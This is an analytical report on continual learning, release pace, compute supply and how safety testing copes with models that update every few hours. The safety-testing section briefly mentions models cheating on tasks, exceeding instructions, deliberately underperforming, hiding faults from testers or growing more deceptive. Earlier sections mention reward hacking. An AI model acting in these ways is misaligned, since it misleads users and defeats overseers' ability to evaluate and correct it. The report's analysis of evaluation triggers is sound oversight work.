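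Reusing old examples helped the simplest RL method when the examples were up to about 25 updates old, but training became unstable when the limit was raised to 50. Cursor can discard old data because it gets billions of new tokens in every cycle, but a company with a few hundred conversations has to reuse its data.

The test was also easier than real use because an automatic checker decided whether each answer followed the rules. Most companies would have to infer this from how their customers behave, as Cursor does.

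### Learning from a hint

Self-distillation did best because it gets more information out of a single attempt. Ordinary RL gives the whole attempt one score. In self-distillation, the model acts as its own teacher. After the model attempts a task, the system shows it the attempt again with a hint, such as an error message, and records which tokens the hint makes more likely at each point. Training then makes the model more likely to produce those tokens without the hint.

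The startup Trajectory is trying this on much larger models. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) summarizes a talk by Trajectory's founder, Ronak Malde, who named Harvey, Decagon and Rogo as companies with early access. Malde reported that training became unstable at around 120 billion weights on tasks that took 50 to 100 tool calls. On a long task, the model drifts away from what the informed version would have done, and the repeated corrections teach it to hesitate, so words such as "wait" and "maybe" became increasingly common in its output. Trajectory now gives less weight to steps where the two versions disagree strongly. Malde says a 120-billion-weight model with this and other changes beat ordinary RL on a test of long office tasks, but he didn't give the scores.

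Hints can also reveal too much. Suppose a customer can't log in, and the hint is that their login token has expired. The model may learn to say that a token has expired without investigating. Like reward hacking, this can make a model look better in training than it is in use. Trajectory has another model rewrite such hints, in this case as advice to check the logs.

Malde calls the field's current state "pseudo-continual" because data arrives all the time, but developers still train on it in batches and then upload a new model. By that standard, Cursor's five-hour cycle is also batch training, though the batches are very frequent.

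### Sixteen robots, one shared model

Robots have more to gain from learning in use, because a kitchen is harder to simulate than a computer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one model on 16 two-armed robots at the same time. Four of the eight tasks involved restocking grocery shelves and refrigerators. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes, and each of these usually took three to five minutes.

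The model first learned from human demonstrations and from recordings of earlier successes and failures. Once the robots were working, each one uploaded its completed attempts to a central computer, which trained the model on these and the older recordings and sent the updated model to all the robots after every 50 training steps. A person could take over when a robot got into trouble, and the system learned from those corrections too. Over four hours, the robots collected about 60 robot-hours of experience. To keep the updates fast, this stage changed only the part of the model that generates movements, not its vision or language parts.

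A robot got a reward only if it finished the whole task, so the system had to learn which earlier movements had made success more likely. It estimated the range of outcomes that could follow from each moment, because an average would have hidden rare successes that the robot could learn to repeat. When Wang and colleagues replaced the range with a single number, the final score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

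| Training | All eight tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human demonstrations | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| RL on recorded data | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| RL on recorded data, then during use | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Most of the overall gain came before the robots started learning on the job. Learning on the job raised the average from 0.88 to 0.95 and accounted for about half of the improvement on the long tasks. Two competing methods that also learned from the robots' own attempts averaged 0.85.

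On long tasks, human judges scored each step separately and gave half a point for a step that needed a second try, so the 0.95 doesn't mean that the robots completed 95% of their tasks. A robot with a 91% chance of getting each of six steps right would complete all six only about 57% of the time, if the steps were independent.

The robots practiced a fixed set of tasks for an afternoon, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the method would perform over months of use in shops and homes. Wang and colleagues also note that their method doesn't explicitly account for safety. That matters more for robots than for coding assistants, because a robot can't undo spilling a kettle the way a program can undo a bad edit. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) has since extended the idea to fleets of up to 96 robots, with no expert demonstrations or corrections during that stage of training.

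## What stands in the way of models that learn continuously?

Training a model on new material tends to damage its earlier abilities. Researchers have reduced this damage in small models, but a company that wants to update a model from daily use also needs frequent feedback, permission to use its customers' data and an affordable way to run different weights for different customers. Notes and long contexts avoid most of these problems, so they will probably remain the usual way for a deployed model to pick up new information.

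### Why new training erases old abilities

The same weights contribute to almost everything a model does, so changing them for one task also changes its answers on others. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

Even a model with only two weights can lose an old task by learning a new one. Suppose it multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. With both weights at 1, the inputs 2 and 1 give 3, which is the right answer to an old task. A new task requires the answer 0 for the inputs 1 and 2, but the model gives 3. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its input until the new answer is right, which leaves the weights at 0.4 and −0.2. On the old task, the model now gives 0.6 instead of 3.

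Weights of 2 and −1 would get both tasks right, and alternating between the two examples during training would find them. Developers therefore often mix old data into new training. But this takes extra computing power, and a company that builds on someone else's model, as Cursor did with Kimi 2.5, may not have the original data.

Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny models more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 overview from Transformer. Making models larger doesn't seem to solve the problem, and there is some evidence that larger language models forget more.

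### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that RL causes less forgetting than supervised training. In supervised training, a model learns to copy example answers, while in RL it learns from its own attempts. One explanation is that these attempts are already likely under the model's current weights, so learning from them changes the weights less. Another is that some RL methods penalize the model for drifting from its earlier behavior.

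Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the tests behind these studies were too easy. One study used datasets two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pretraining. Another used a single jigsaw task. Luo and colleagues built a benchmark called MRCL from five datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medical images, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They trained a four-billion-weight model on all five in sequence. The last column below is calculated from their averages:

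| Method | Score right after each task | Score after all five | Average loss on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 62.8% | 40.3% | 28 points |
| GRPO (RL) | 59.3% | 48.5% | 14 points |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 8 points |
| GSPO (RL) | 70.1% | 55.9% | 18 points |
| CPO (their own RL method) | 69.7% | 67.3% | 3 points |

RL clearly causes forgetting. After training on all five tasks, the GRPO model scored 15% on navigation, down from 21% before any of this training. But the same results support the earlier finding that RL causes less forgetting than supervised training, since the two standard RL methods without a penalty led to about half to two thirds as much loss in performance.

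Training also weakened skills the model had learned in pretraining. Its average score on 11 other benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO and to 44.9% after supervised training.

Luo and colleagues think the usual drift penalty fails because it measures drift on the new task, while forgetting depends on drift on the old ones. They prove a limit on how much the old score can change:

largest change in score = range of scores × √(½ × tokens per answer × average drift per token)

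Drift here is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the old model's. It has to be measured on the old task. If answers are 100 tokens long, scores run from 0 to 1, and the drift is 0.0002 per token, the model's score on that task can change by at most 0.1.

A company often no longer has the data from an old task, so CPO instead marks the weights that moved most during each task and penalizes later changes to them. The final score was only 56.2% when Luo and colleagues protected random weights instead, and only 57.4% when they penalized the square of each change. A squared penalty barely discourages small changes that add up across many weights.

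CPO is promising, but the list of protected weights grows with every task, and five tasks are too few to show whether the model eventually has too few unprotected weights left to learn new ones. The model also lost 19 points on RealWorldQA, a test of questions about real-world scenes, even though its average on the 11 benchmarks rose. Accuracy tests can also miss some damage. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) reports that a model can keep giving correct answers after further training while relying on different evidence.

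### How Google's sleep framework works

In October 2026, Google Research announced a method that gives new material its own weights, in *The sleep framework*. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. An earlier version of the paper appeared in September 2025.

The sleep framework adds stages of memory between a model's temporary context and its fixed weights, an idea from Google's earlier work on Nested Learning. One block of weights might change every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. Before a fast block changes, the system copies what it has learned into the slower one:

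1. The system pauses new input and calculates the fast block's next weights, but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights, called a low-rank expert, to the slower block.
3. It trains only these new weights, until the model with the updated fast block answers as the old model did. All other weights stay frozen, so this step can't overwrite them.
4. It applies the update to the fast block and clears the experts that block had collected, which makes room for new material.
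5. In a stage called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about the recent material. The system trains temporary copies of the model on the most promising texts, and rewards the model for texts that improve a copy's results.

In one test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their pretraining. A model that learned them one after the other from its context lost most of what it had gained. The sleep model, with three stages of memory, did almost as well learning them in sequence as it did learning each language alone.

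Another test asked questions about passages the model had studied but could no longer see:

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method with self-written training texts | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep framework | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep framework without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

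Most of the gain came from the practice texts, which SEAL also uses, so the rest of the framework added only two or three points. The model still got more than half of the questions wrong. For facts like these, a company would do better to store the passages and let the model look them up.

The framework also improved mathematical reasoning. An eight-billion-weight model's score on one competition test rose from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.4% after GRPO. Behrouz and colleagues report nearly perfect results on a memory test with up to 10 million tokens.

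The language models in the main tests had at most about eight billion weights, and none of the tests resembled months of varied work. Behrouz and colleagues also suggest reserving space for new experts in advance, which means the space can run out.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes models "forget a little bit less". His main objection also applies to the sleep framework, because people still choose and package the training material in nearly all of its tests.

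### Slow feedback and private data

Even a model that never forgot would need feedback to learn from, and Cursor expects feedback to arrive less often as agents take on longer jobs. To tell whether a change raised the success rate from 50% to 55%, a company needs roughly 1,600 results from each version, or 3,200 in total. A hundred agents can produce that many in under three hours if each task takes five minutes, but they need almost 11 days if each task takes eight hours.

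Some products get hardly any reliable feedback. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn from many instruments in a factory, but in a home it can learn only from people's occasional reactions. A company can train a second model to estimate the missing rewards, but this increases the risk of reward hacking.

Private data is harder to handle in weights than in a database. A company can delete a stored conversation, but it has no simple way to remove what a shared model has learned from it. Models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, so one customer's trade secret could appear in an answer to another.

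AI companies have a strong incentive to get customers' permission to train on their sessions. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that they will offer discounts to customers who agree and may refuse their best models to those who don't. Consent under such pressure would not be entirely voluntary, especially for employees whose employer accepts the terms.

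### What separate weights cost

Giving each customer separate weights keeps their data apart, and the provider can delete a customer's weights on request. But customers with different weights can't share a batch. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its chips fully, and that serving one person alone could be over 100 times less efficient. A large customer might have enough traffic to fill batches by itself, but a small one wouldn't.

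A low-rank adapter can store a model's updates in far less space than a full copy of its weights. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192. Together they have 262,144 numbers, 1/256 as many as the full matrix. If a model has 80 layers and the adapter covers four matrices of this size in each, the whole adapter has about 84 million numbers and takes up 168 megabytes at two bytes each.

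If the model has 70 billion 8-bit weights and the provider has 500 customers, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Full copy for each customer | Shared model with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 35,000 GB | 154 GB |
| Nvidia B300s needed to hold them | At least 122 | 1 |
| Data read to write one token for each of 100 customers | 7,000 GB | 87 GB |

If all 100 customers used exactly the same weights, the chip would read 70 gigabytes, so adapters increase the amount it reads by only about a quarter. These figures exclude KV caches, which every customer needs with or without an adapter.

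A small adapter can't hold everything a customer might want the model to learn. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for changing recipes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Repeated training can also overwrite what an adapter learned earlier, though the original model stays intact.

### The case for models that never stop learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that RL systems should go on learning after release. Their argument has four premises:

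1. A problem calls for continual learning if the best possible system for it would never stop learning.
2. Most real environments are too complex for a system to find an ideal fixed strategy with the memory, data and computing power it has. Checkers is an exception, because a program has solved the game completely.
3. Environments also change. A system's own actions can change them, as can outside events, new goals and situations that never came up in training.
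4. Many deployed systems still receive a trustworthy measure of how well they are doing, such as sales or accepted suggestions.

When all this holds, they conclude, a company that freezes its system gives up performance it could have had.

Their best example is Lyft, which in 2021 began using RL to match drivers with riders and let the system learn from the results as they came in. Every match moves a driver to another part of the city, which changes the matches available later. According to Behdin and colleagues, the system added more than $30 million a year in revenue and let drivers complete millions more rides. Lyft tested it by switching back and forth between the old and new methods.

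The argument is convincing against leaving a model unchanged forever, which few AI companies do, but much weaker for updating a model every few hours. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a form of continual learning, and object mainly to people deciding when it happens. For a large language model, that may be an advantage, since someone can check for forgetting before each release. Their two main commercial examples, Lyft and Cursor's Tab, also get fast, plentiful feedback on small decisions, while an agent that spends a week on a legal case does not.

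### Are notes and longer contexts enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that weight updates are essential. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that broad training and learning within the context may be enough for most of AI's economic value. A context of a million tokens holds what a person might take days or weeks to read. A coding agent can read a company's code in one session, while a new employee might need months to learn it. Amodei said that Claude Code customers rarely complain that it lacks experience at their company.

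Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that he expects simply scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

Companies are also improving external memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, looks for patterns and reorganizes its stored notes. Anthropic also calls this dreaming, but it changes the notes, whereas Google's method changes the weights. Customers can read, correct or delete a note, which is impossible with a weight. One difficulty, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out, is that the agent has to decide what to record before it knows its next task.

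Very long contexts are expensive. An agent that took in 40,000 tokens a day would accumulate about 7 million in six months. For the earlier 60-layer example model, the KV cache for those tokens would take up nearly 900 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory of three B300s and about 5,000 times the size of the adapter above. Designs like Kimi K3's need much less memory, but the agent still has to find the relevant parts of all that text. Dwarkesh Patel said in the interview that users notice models getting worse with very long contexts. Amodei replied that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than they serve, and called it an engineering problem.

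The more fundamental objection is that people can't write down everything they learn. Dwarkesh Patel compares AI agents to a line of students who each try the saxophone once and leave notes for the next. Nobody will play well on the first try, however long the line is. He also thinks programming is a misleading example, because code is already a written record of what a newcomer needs to know. A video editor who has learned a client's taste over six months has no such record.

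Experiments with text memory have had mixed results, which support both sides. Notes work well for facts, preferences and procedures, which probably cover most of what a company needs its AI to remember. Skills that are hard to describe need changes to the weights, but a developer can often make those changes in its next regular release. Frequent weight updates are therefore most useful for products like Cursor's, which have many users who do similar work and react quickly.

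### When do experts expect continual learning to work?

Transformer collected several forecasts in January 2026. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gave a more detailed one, and Amodei's comes from the February interview:

| Forecaster | Forecast | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | Solved in 2026 | A "satisfying" solution, with no further definition |
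| Dwarkesh Patel | First versions in 2026, human level 5 to 10 years later | Learning on the job as well as a person does |
| Dario Amodei | A "good chance" by early 2028 | One model that learns on the job, possibly just through longer context |
| Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI | Three to five major papers away | Not defined |
| Bing Liu | No date | A model that collects its own training data, works out what problem to solve and keeps its old memories |

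Amodei and Dwarkesh Patel disagree less than their dates suggest, because they have different standards. A model with a context of 100 million tokens could satisfy Amodei even if it learned nothing permanently. Patel wants a model that improves at a job through ordinary feedback, without a special training program for each small task. Patel asked Amodei when an AI would match a human video editor with six months' experience. Amodei gave roughly even odds that it would take one to three years, and at least 95% that it would happen within ten.

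Patel expects progress to be gradual, as it was with learning from context, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving. The first half of his forecast has largely come true, because Cursor was updating a large model from live use by March 2026. Douglas's forecast looks wrong with less than four weeks of the year left, unless Cursor's method or text memory counts as a satisfying solution. No published method yet lets a leading model learn varied work for months without forgetting or depending on people to prepare its training.

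Amodei's forecast is plausible because longer contexts and better notes would be enough to fulfill it. Liu's standard is much harder to meet, and nothing published by December 2026 comes close.

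## Will new infrastructure speed up the release and use of models?

More chips let developers update their models more often and run far more AI agents, but the extra chips haven't yet shortened the time between generations of models. How quickly companies put a new model to use depends heavily on its cost and how easily they can check its work.

### Faster updates, slower generations

Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, according to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026). Argon came on September 30, Carbon on October 28, and Hydrogen and Neon in mid-November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) puts the four releases between October 13 and November 18, or about five weeks. The time spans differ because Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, announced Argon on September 30 in *Gemini 4 Argon*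 (2026), but it wasn't open to everyone until 13 days later.

The pace looks less unusual when new generations and updates are counted separately:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 34 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | 45 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About 56 weeks |
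| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 18 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2, November 2026 | About 10 weeks |

OpenAI took an average of nine weeks to release each of its two updates to GPT-5, and about five weeks for each of its two updates to GPT-6. The time between Google's model generations grew longer. Companies choose their own version numbers, so the gaps between generations are only a rough guide to the pace of releases.

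Google and OpenAI released at least ten models between them from September to mid-November 2026. Argon and GPT-6 Astra each began a new generation. GPT-6.1 Sol and the GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol were updates, and most of the others were cheaper or faster models. 羅 (2026) explains in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* that Carbon is for hard problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen is for quick everyday tasks, and Neon sits between them and costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The names don't show how many separate base models these releases are built on.

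This pattern fits how companies now train models. A new generation often needs a new base model, while an update may need only more reinforcement learning, much of which can run on scattered chips.

Epoch AI counts notable models whose new training run used more than 10²⁶ operations. The first was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. If trends continue, the count will reach around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If it grows at a steady rate between those dates, developers would add about 95 models in 2029, or one every four days. Most won't be leading models, because training runs of that size will be ordinary by then.

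### When would agents run short of chips?

A finished model still needs chips to run on. A company without enough chips can cap how much each customer uses, raise prices, or give access to one group of customers at a time.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's chips could produce. It assumes that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, run the open Chinese model Kimi K2.6:

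| Length of each prompt | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, so the chips could easily handle everyone's short questions, but perhaps not everyone's agents, which use long prompts.

Epoch AI expected demand to grow about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. With 25,000-token prompts, demand would overtake supply in spring 2026 if demand started at 4 billion tokens per second, but in early 2029 if it started at 200 million tokens per second. The estimate therefore supports the direction of the trend much more strongly than it supports any particular date.

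The shortage is less severe than these figures suggest, for two reasons. The calculation leaves out prompt caching, which lets servers skip most of the work of reading an agent's long prompts. The world's capacity to run agents has also grown faster than 3.4-fold a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

Epoch AI predicted that a shortage would raise the price of the best models while everyday users moved to smaller ones. OpenAI's September 2026 prices fit this prediction because GPT-6 Astra cost more per token than GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6 Sol cost less. But Astra also had few rivals, which could explain its higher price without a shortage.

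### Capacity or safety?

From outside, a limit imposed for lack of chips can look much like one imposed for safety. These cases have different causes:

| Case | Limit | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Subscribers paying $200 a month got it first, those paying $20 about a week later | Capacity |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, early 2026 | 6 to 12 times the normal price | Capacity |
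| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol | Running costs, few rivals or both |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Security experts and selected partners only, at first | Safety |

GPT-4.5 is the clearest case, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the company was out of GPUs. Fast mode is a milder example, because each customer who buys it leaves less capacity for others.

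Google's Argon model can find and repair security flaws, according to *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* (גינזבורג, 2026). Attackers could use the same skill, so giving security experts access first gives defenders time to fix the flaws the model finds. A chip shortage alone would have given Google little reason to choose those users. The 13-day delay was also much shorter than the 45 weeks since Gemini 3 Pro.

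Some customers also limit how much they spend on models. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, so an engineer near the limit has a strong reason to use the cheaper model for routine work.

### Nearly two billion agents

How many agents could the coming hardware run? Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count one continuously running session of a model as one agent. Their calculation is short:

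agents = GPUs that the memory supply allows × agents that one GPU can run at once

For the first number, they took projected shipments of HBM from 2025 through 2027, since memory limits chip production, and worked out how many chips like Nvidia's GB300 it would be enough for. The second number depends on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the results:

| Model | Agents at once |
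|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 to 60 million |
| Leading models in general | 30 to 170 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion |

An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so the 1.9 billion agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

That figure is an upper bound because it is based on every chip running agents on a cheap model. Companies also need chips for training, research and chatbots, and some chips will sit unused until buildings and power are available. In a separate revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of computing power serves paying customers. At that share, the chips would support about 380 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 6 to 34 million on leading models.

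The weakest assumption is that an hour of an agent's time is comparable to an hour of a person's. Agents can work much faster than people, but the quality varies, and a failed attempt may be worth nothing. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, but warned that people can do many tasks that AI can't do with any amount of computing power. That was still true in November 2026, when all six models Epoch AI tried on its own work fell short.

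It is also unclear who would pay for them. Li and Bye calculate that the 20% share would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices could fall enough to close the gap without leaving chips idle, since the price of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. But AI companies would then earn less from each chip than they do now.

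### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build their successors, which can then help more with the next round. Google described this process twice within two months, and the two accounts seem to conflict.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. By then AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code. But about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people, The News International reports.

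In an interview with the *Financial Times* published on November 29, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs without people.

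Both accounts can be true because the report assessed Argon, while the interview also covered the three models that followed. AI may help a lab produce versions of an existing model faster without bringing the next generation sooner, and the release dates fit this pattern.

The October report is the better evidence of the two because it rests on a measured trend. But Google has a reason to prefer a reassuring result in a safety report, just as its AI chief has a reason to sound confident in an interview. The autumn's pace also has other explanations. Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini's development in an August reorganization, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. According to Stewart, results by October from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, a test of whether leading models can automate AI research, also showed that they could not yet do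 so.

### The queue for experiments

Writing code is only part of AI research, so automating it has a limited effect on the total time:

speedup = 1 ÷ (share of time unchanged + share sped up ÷ factor)

Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole project then goes about 1.6 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04)). Even if writing code took no time, the project would go less than 1.7 times as fast.

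Much of the remaining time goes to running experiments, which need chips. If a lab has 100,000 chips for experiments and each test occupies 1,000 of them for a day, it can run 100 tests a day, whether 200 people or a million agents are proposing them. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project expected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. Those AIs would still share the rest of the company's chips for their experiments.

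AI could help labs learn more from each experiment. If one test in ten teaches a lab something useful and AI raises that to three in ten, the lab learns three times as much from the same chips. AI can also write more efficient training code or find ways to test an idea on a smaller model. This may matter soon, because AI agents already control part of the computing power that Google uses to develop Gemini, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

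A slowdown in chip supply late in the decade would therefore slow both research and service to customers, unless AI became much better at choosing experiments. That improvement is possible, but there was no sign of it in Google's steady capability trend up to October.

### Do people and organizations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. A hospital that buys a better model, for example, still has to decide who checks its advice, who is liable for mistakes and how the staff's work should change. Kapoor and his coauthors consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks.

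The strongest evidence against them is how fast people have adopted agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions have spread rapidly since November 2025 and dominated the work of commercial AI servers by August 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion, according to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026).

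Customers who already use AI can also switch models almost immediately. Google released Neon on November 18, and by the end of the month it had passed OpenAI in customer spending on OpenRouter, according to 商傳媒. A company that has connected an agent to its files and tests may only need to change the model name in its settings.

These figures measure use, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are writing about effects. Tokens are a particularly poor measure of effects because agents use most of them to reread text they have already processed. Developers who switch from OpenAI to Google are also not new users of AI.

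Their view is therefore convincing for most of the economy, but less so for programming, where automatic tests can check much of the work and companies have already reorganized around agents. Cheaper models will probably widen the gap between programming and other work through 2029. A software team with good tests can adopt a new model within days of its release. A law firm gains little from faster drafting if a partner still has to read every page.

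## How can a model be safety-tested if it keeps changing?

Thorough safety testing takes weeks and examines one fixed version of a model. If the model changes every few hours, users will be on a different version long before the testers finish. The results stay useful as long as the new versions behave like the tested one. Developers can check that fairly easily for common faults, but not for rare faults or ones the model has learned to hide.

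### What testers do before a release

The developer picks a checkpoint and freezes it, so that everyone tests the same weights. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon gives a good idea of what follows:

1. Testers try to bring out the model's full abilities, for example with better prompts and tools, so that they don't underestimate it.
2. They measure how much it could help someone build weapons, break into computers or manipulate people, and compare the results with danger levels set in advance.
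3. They look for bad behavior, such as cheating on tasks, exceeding instructions or doing badly on a test on purpose.
4. They attack the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers.
5. Outside organizations run tests of their own.
6. The company writes up the results and decides whether to release the model.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

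Companies rarely publish how long safety testing and review take. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report but doesn't require them to run the tests themselves.

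Cursor's five-hour update cycle allows about 134 updates in four weeks. If every version of Composer had needed a four-week test before release, about 134 tests would have been running at once. The training would also have suffered, because users' reactions would have come from a version about 134 updates old, roughly twice as far behind as the data on which the *COPC* method stayed stable.

The largest developers don't face this problem yet. OpenAI's autumn updates to GPT-6 came about five weeks apart, so a four-week test would just fit between them.

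### What sets off a new evaluation?

Nobody runs the full set of tests on every version, so each company needs a rule for when to repeat them. Anthropic's rule is in its scaling policy. OpenAI's is in its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach. Google's is in version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. The EU has separate rules for the original developer of a general-purpose model and for other companies that modify it.

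| Rule | What requires a new assessment | Would many small updates trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Releasing a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed | Yes, once the total gain is large enough |
| OpenAI | A new or updated model that could plausibly reach a danger level its existing safeguards don't cover | Only if OpenAI keeps track of the total gain |
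| Google | The first release of a new frontier model, then versions with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Depends on which earlier version Google compares them with |
| EU, original developer | A change that undermines the earlier case for accepting the risks | Only if the developer notices |
| EU, other companies | Using more than a third of the original model's training computation | Hardly ever |

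Anthropic's rule handles small updates best because it specifies that a model is compared with the last version Anthropic publicly analyzed. Suppose each update adds 0.2 points to a capability score, and a gain of 5 points counts as significant. No update would qualify if it were compared with the version just before it, but the 25th would qualify under Anthropic's rule. With an update every five hours, that would take about five days. But a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, also counts as a public analysis. If Anthropic published a short risk analysis with every small update, each update would be compared only with the one before it.

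The three company rules respond mainly to increases in capability. A version that is no more capable than the last but more willing to deceive its users might not trigger any of them. The companies also decide for themselves what counts as "significant" or "material". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

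Safety reviews on a fixed schedule take place however often a company updates its model. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, regardless of what it has released since the last one. A company on a five-hour cycle would produce roughly 430 to 880 versions between reports, and the newer report could describe a version up to 30 days old, or 144 updates behind. Anthropic's May 2025 policy also required a new assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

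Another solution is to judge the pace of progress instead of a single model. Anthropic considers its AI research threshold met if AI seems to be doubling the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expected and not on any current model. In the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, the company said that the model itself probably hadn't met it. A developer can't avoid this kind of rule by dividing its progress into small steps, but the rule depends on a forecast that outsiders can't easily check.

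### Why the EU's one-third rule misses small updates

The one-third figure comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission presents the figure as indicative and open to revision.

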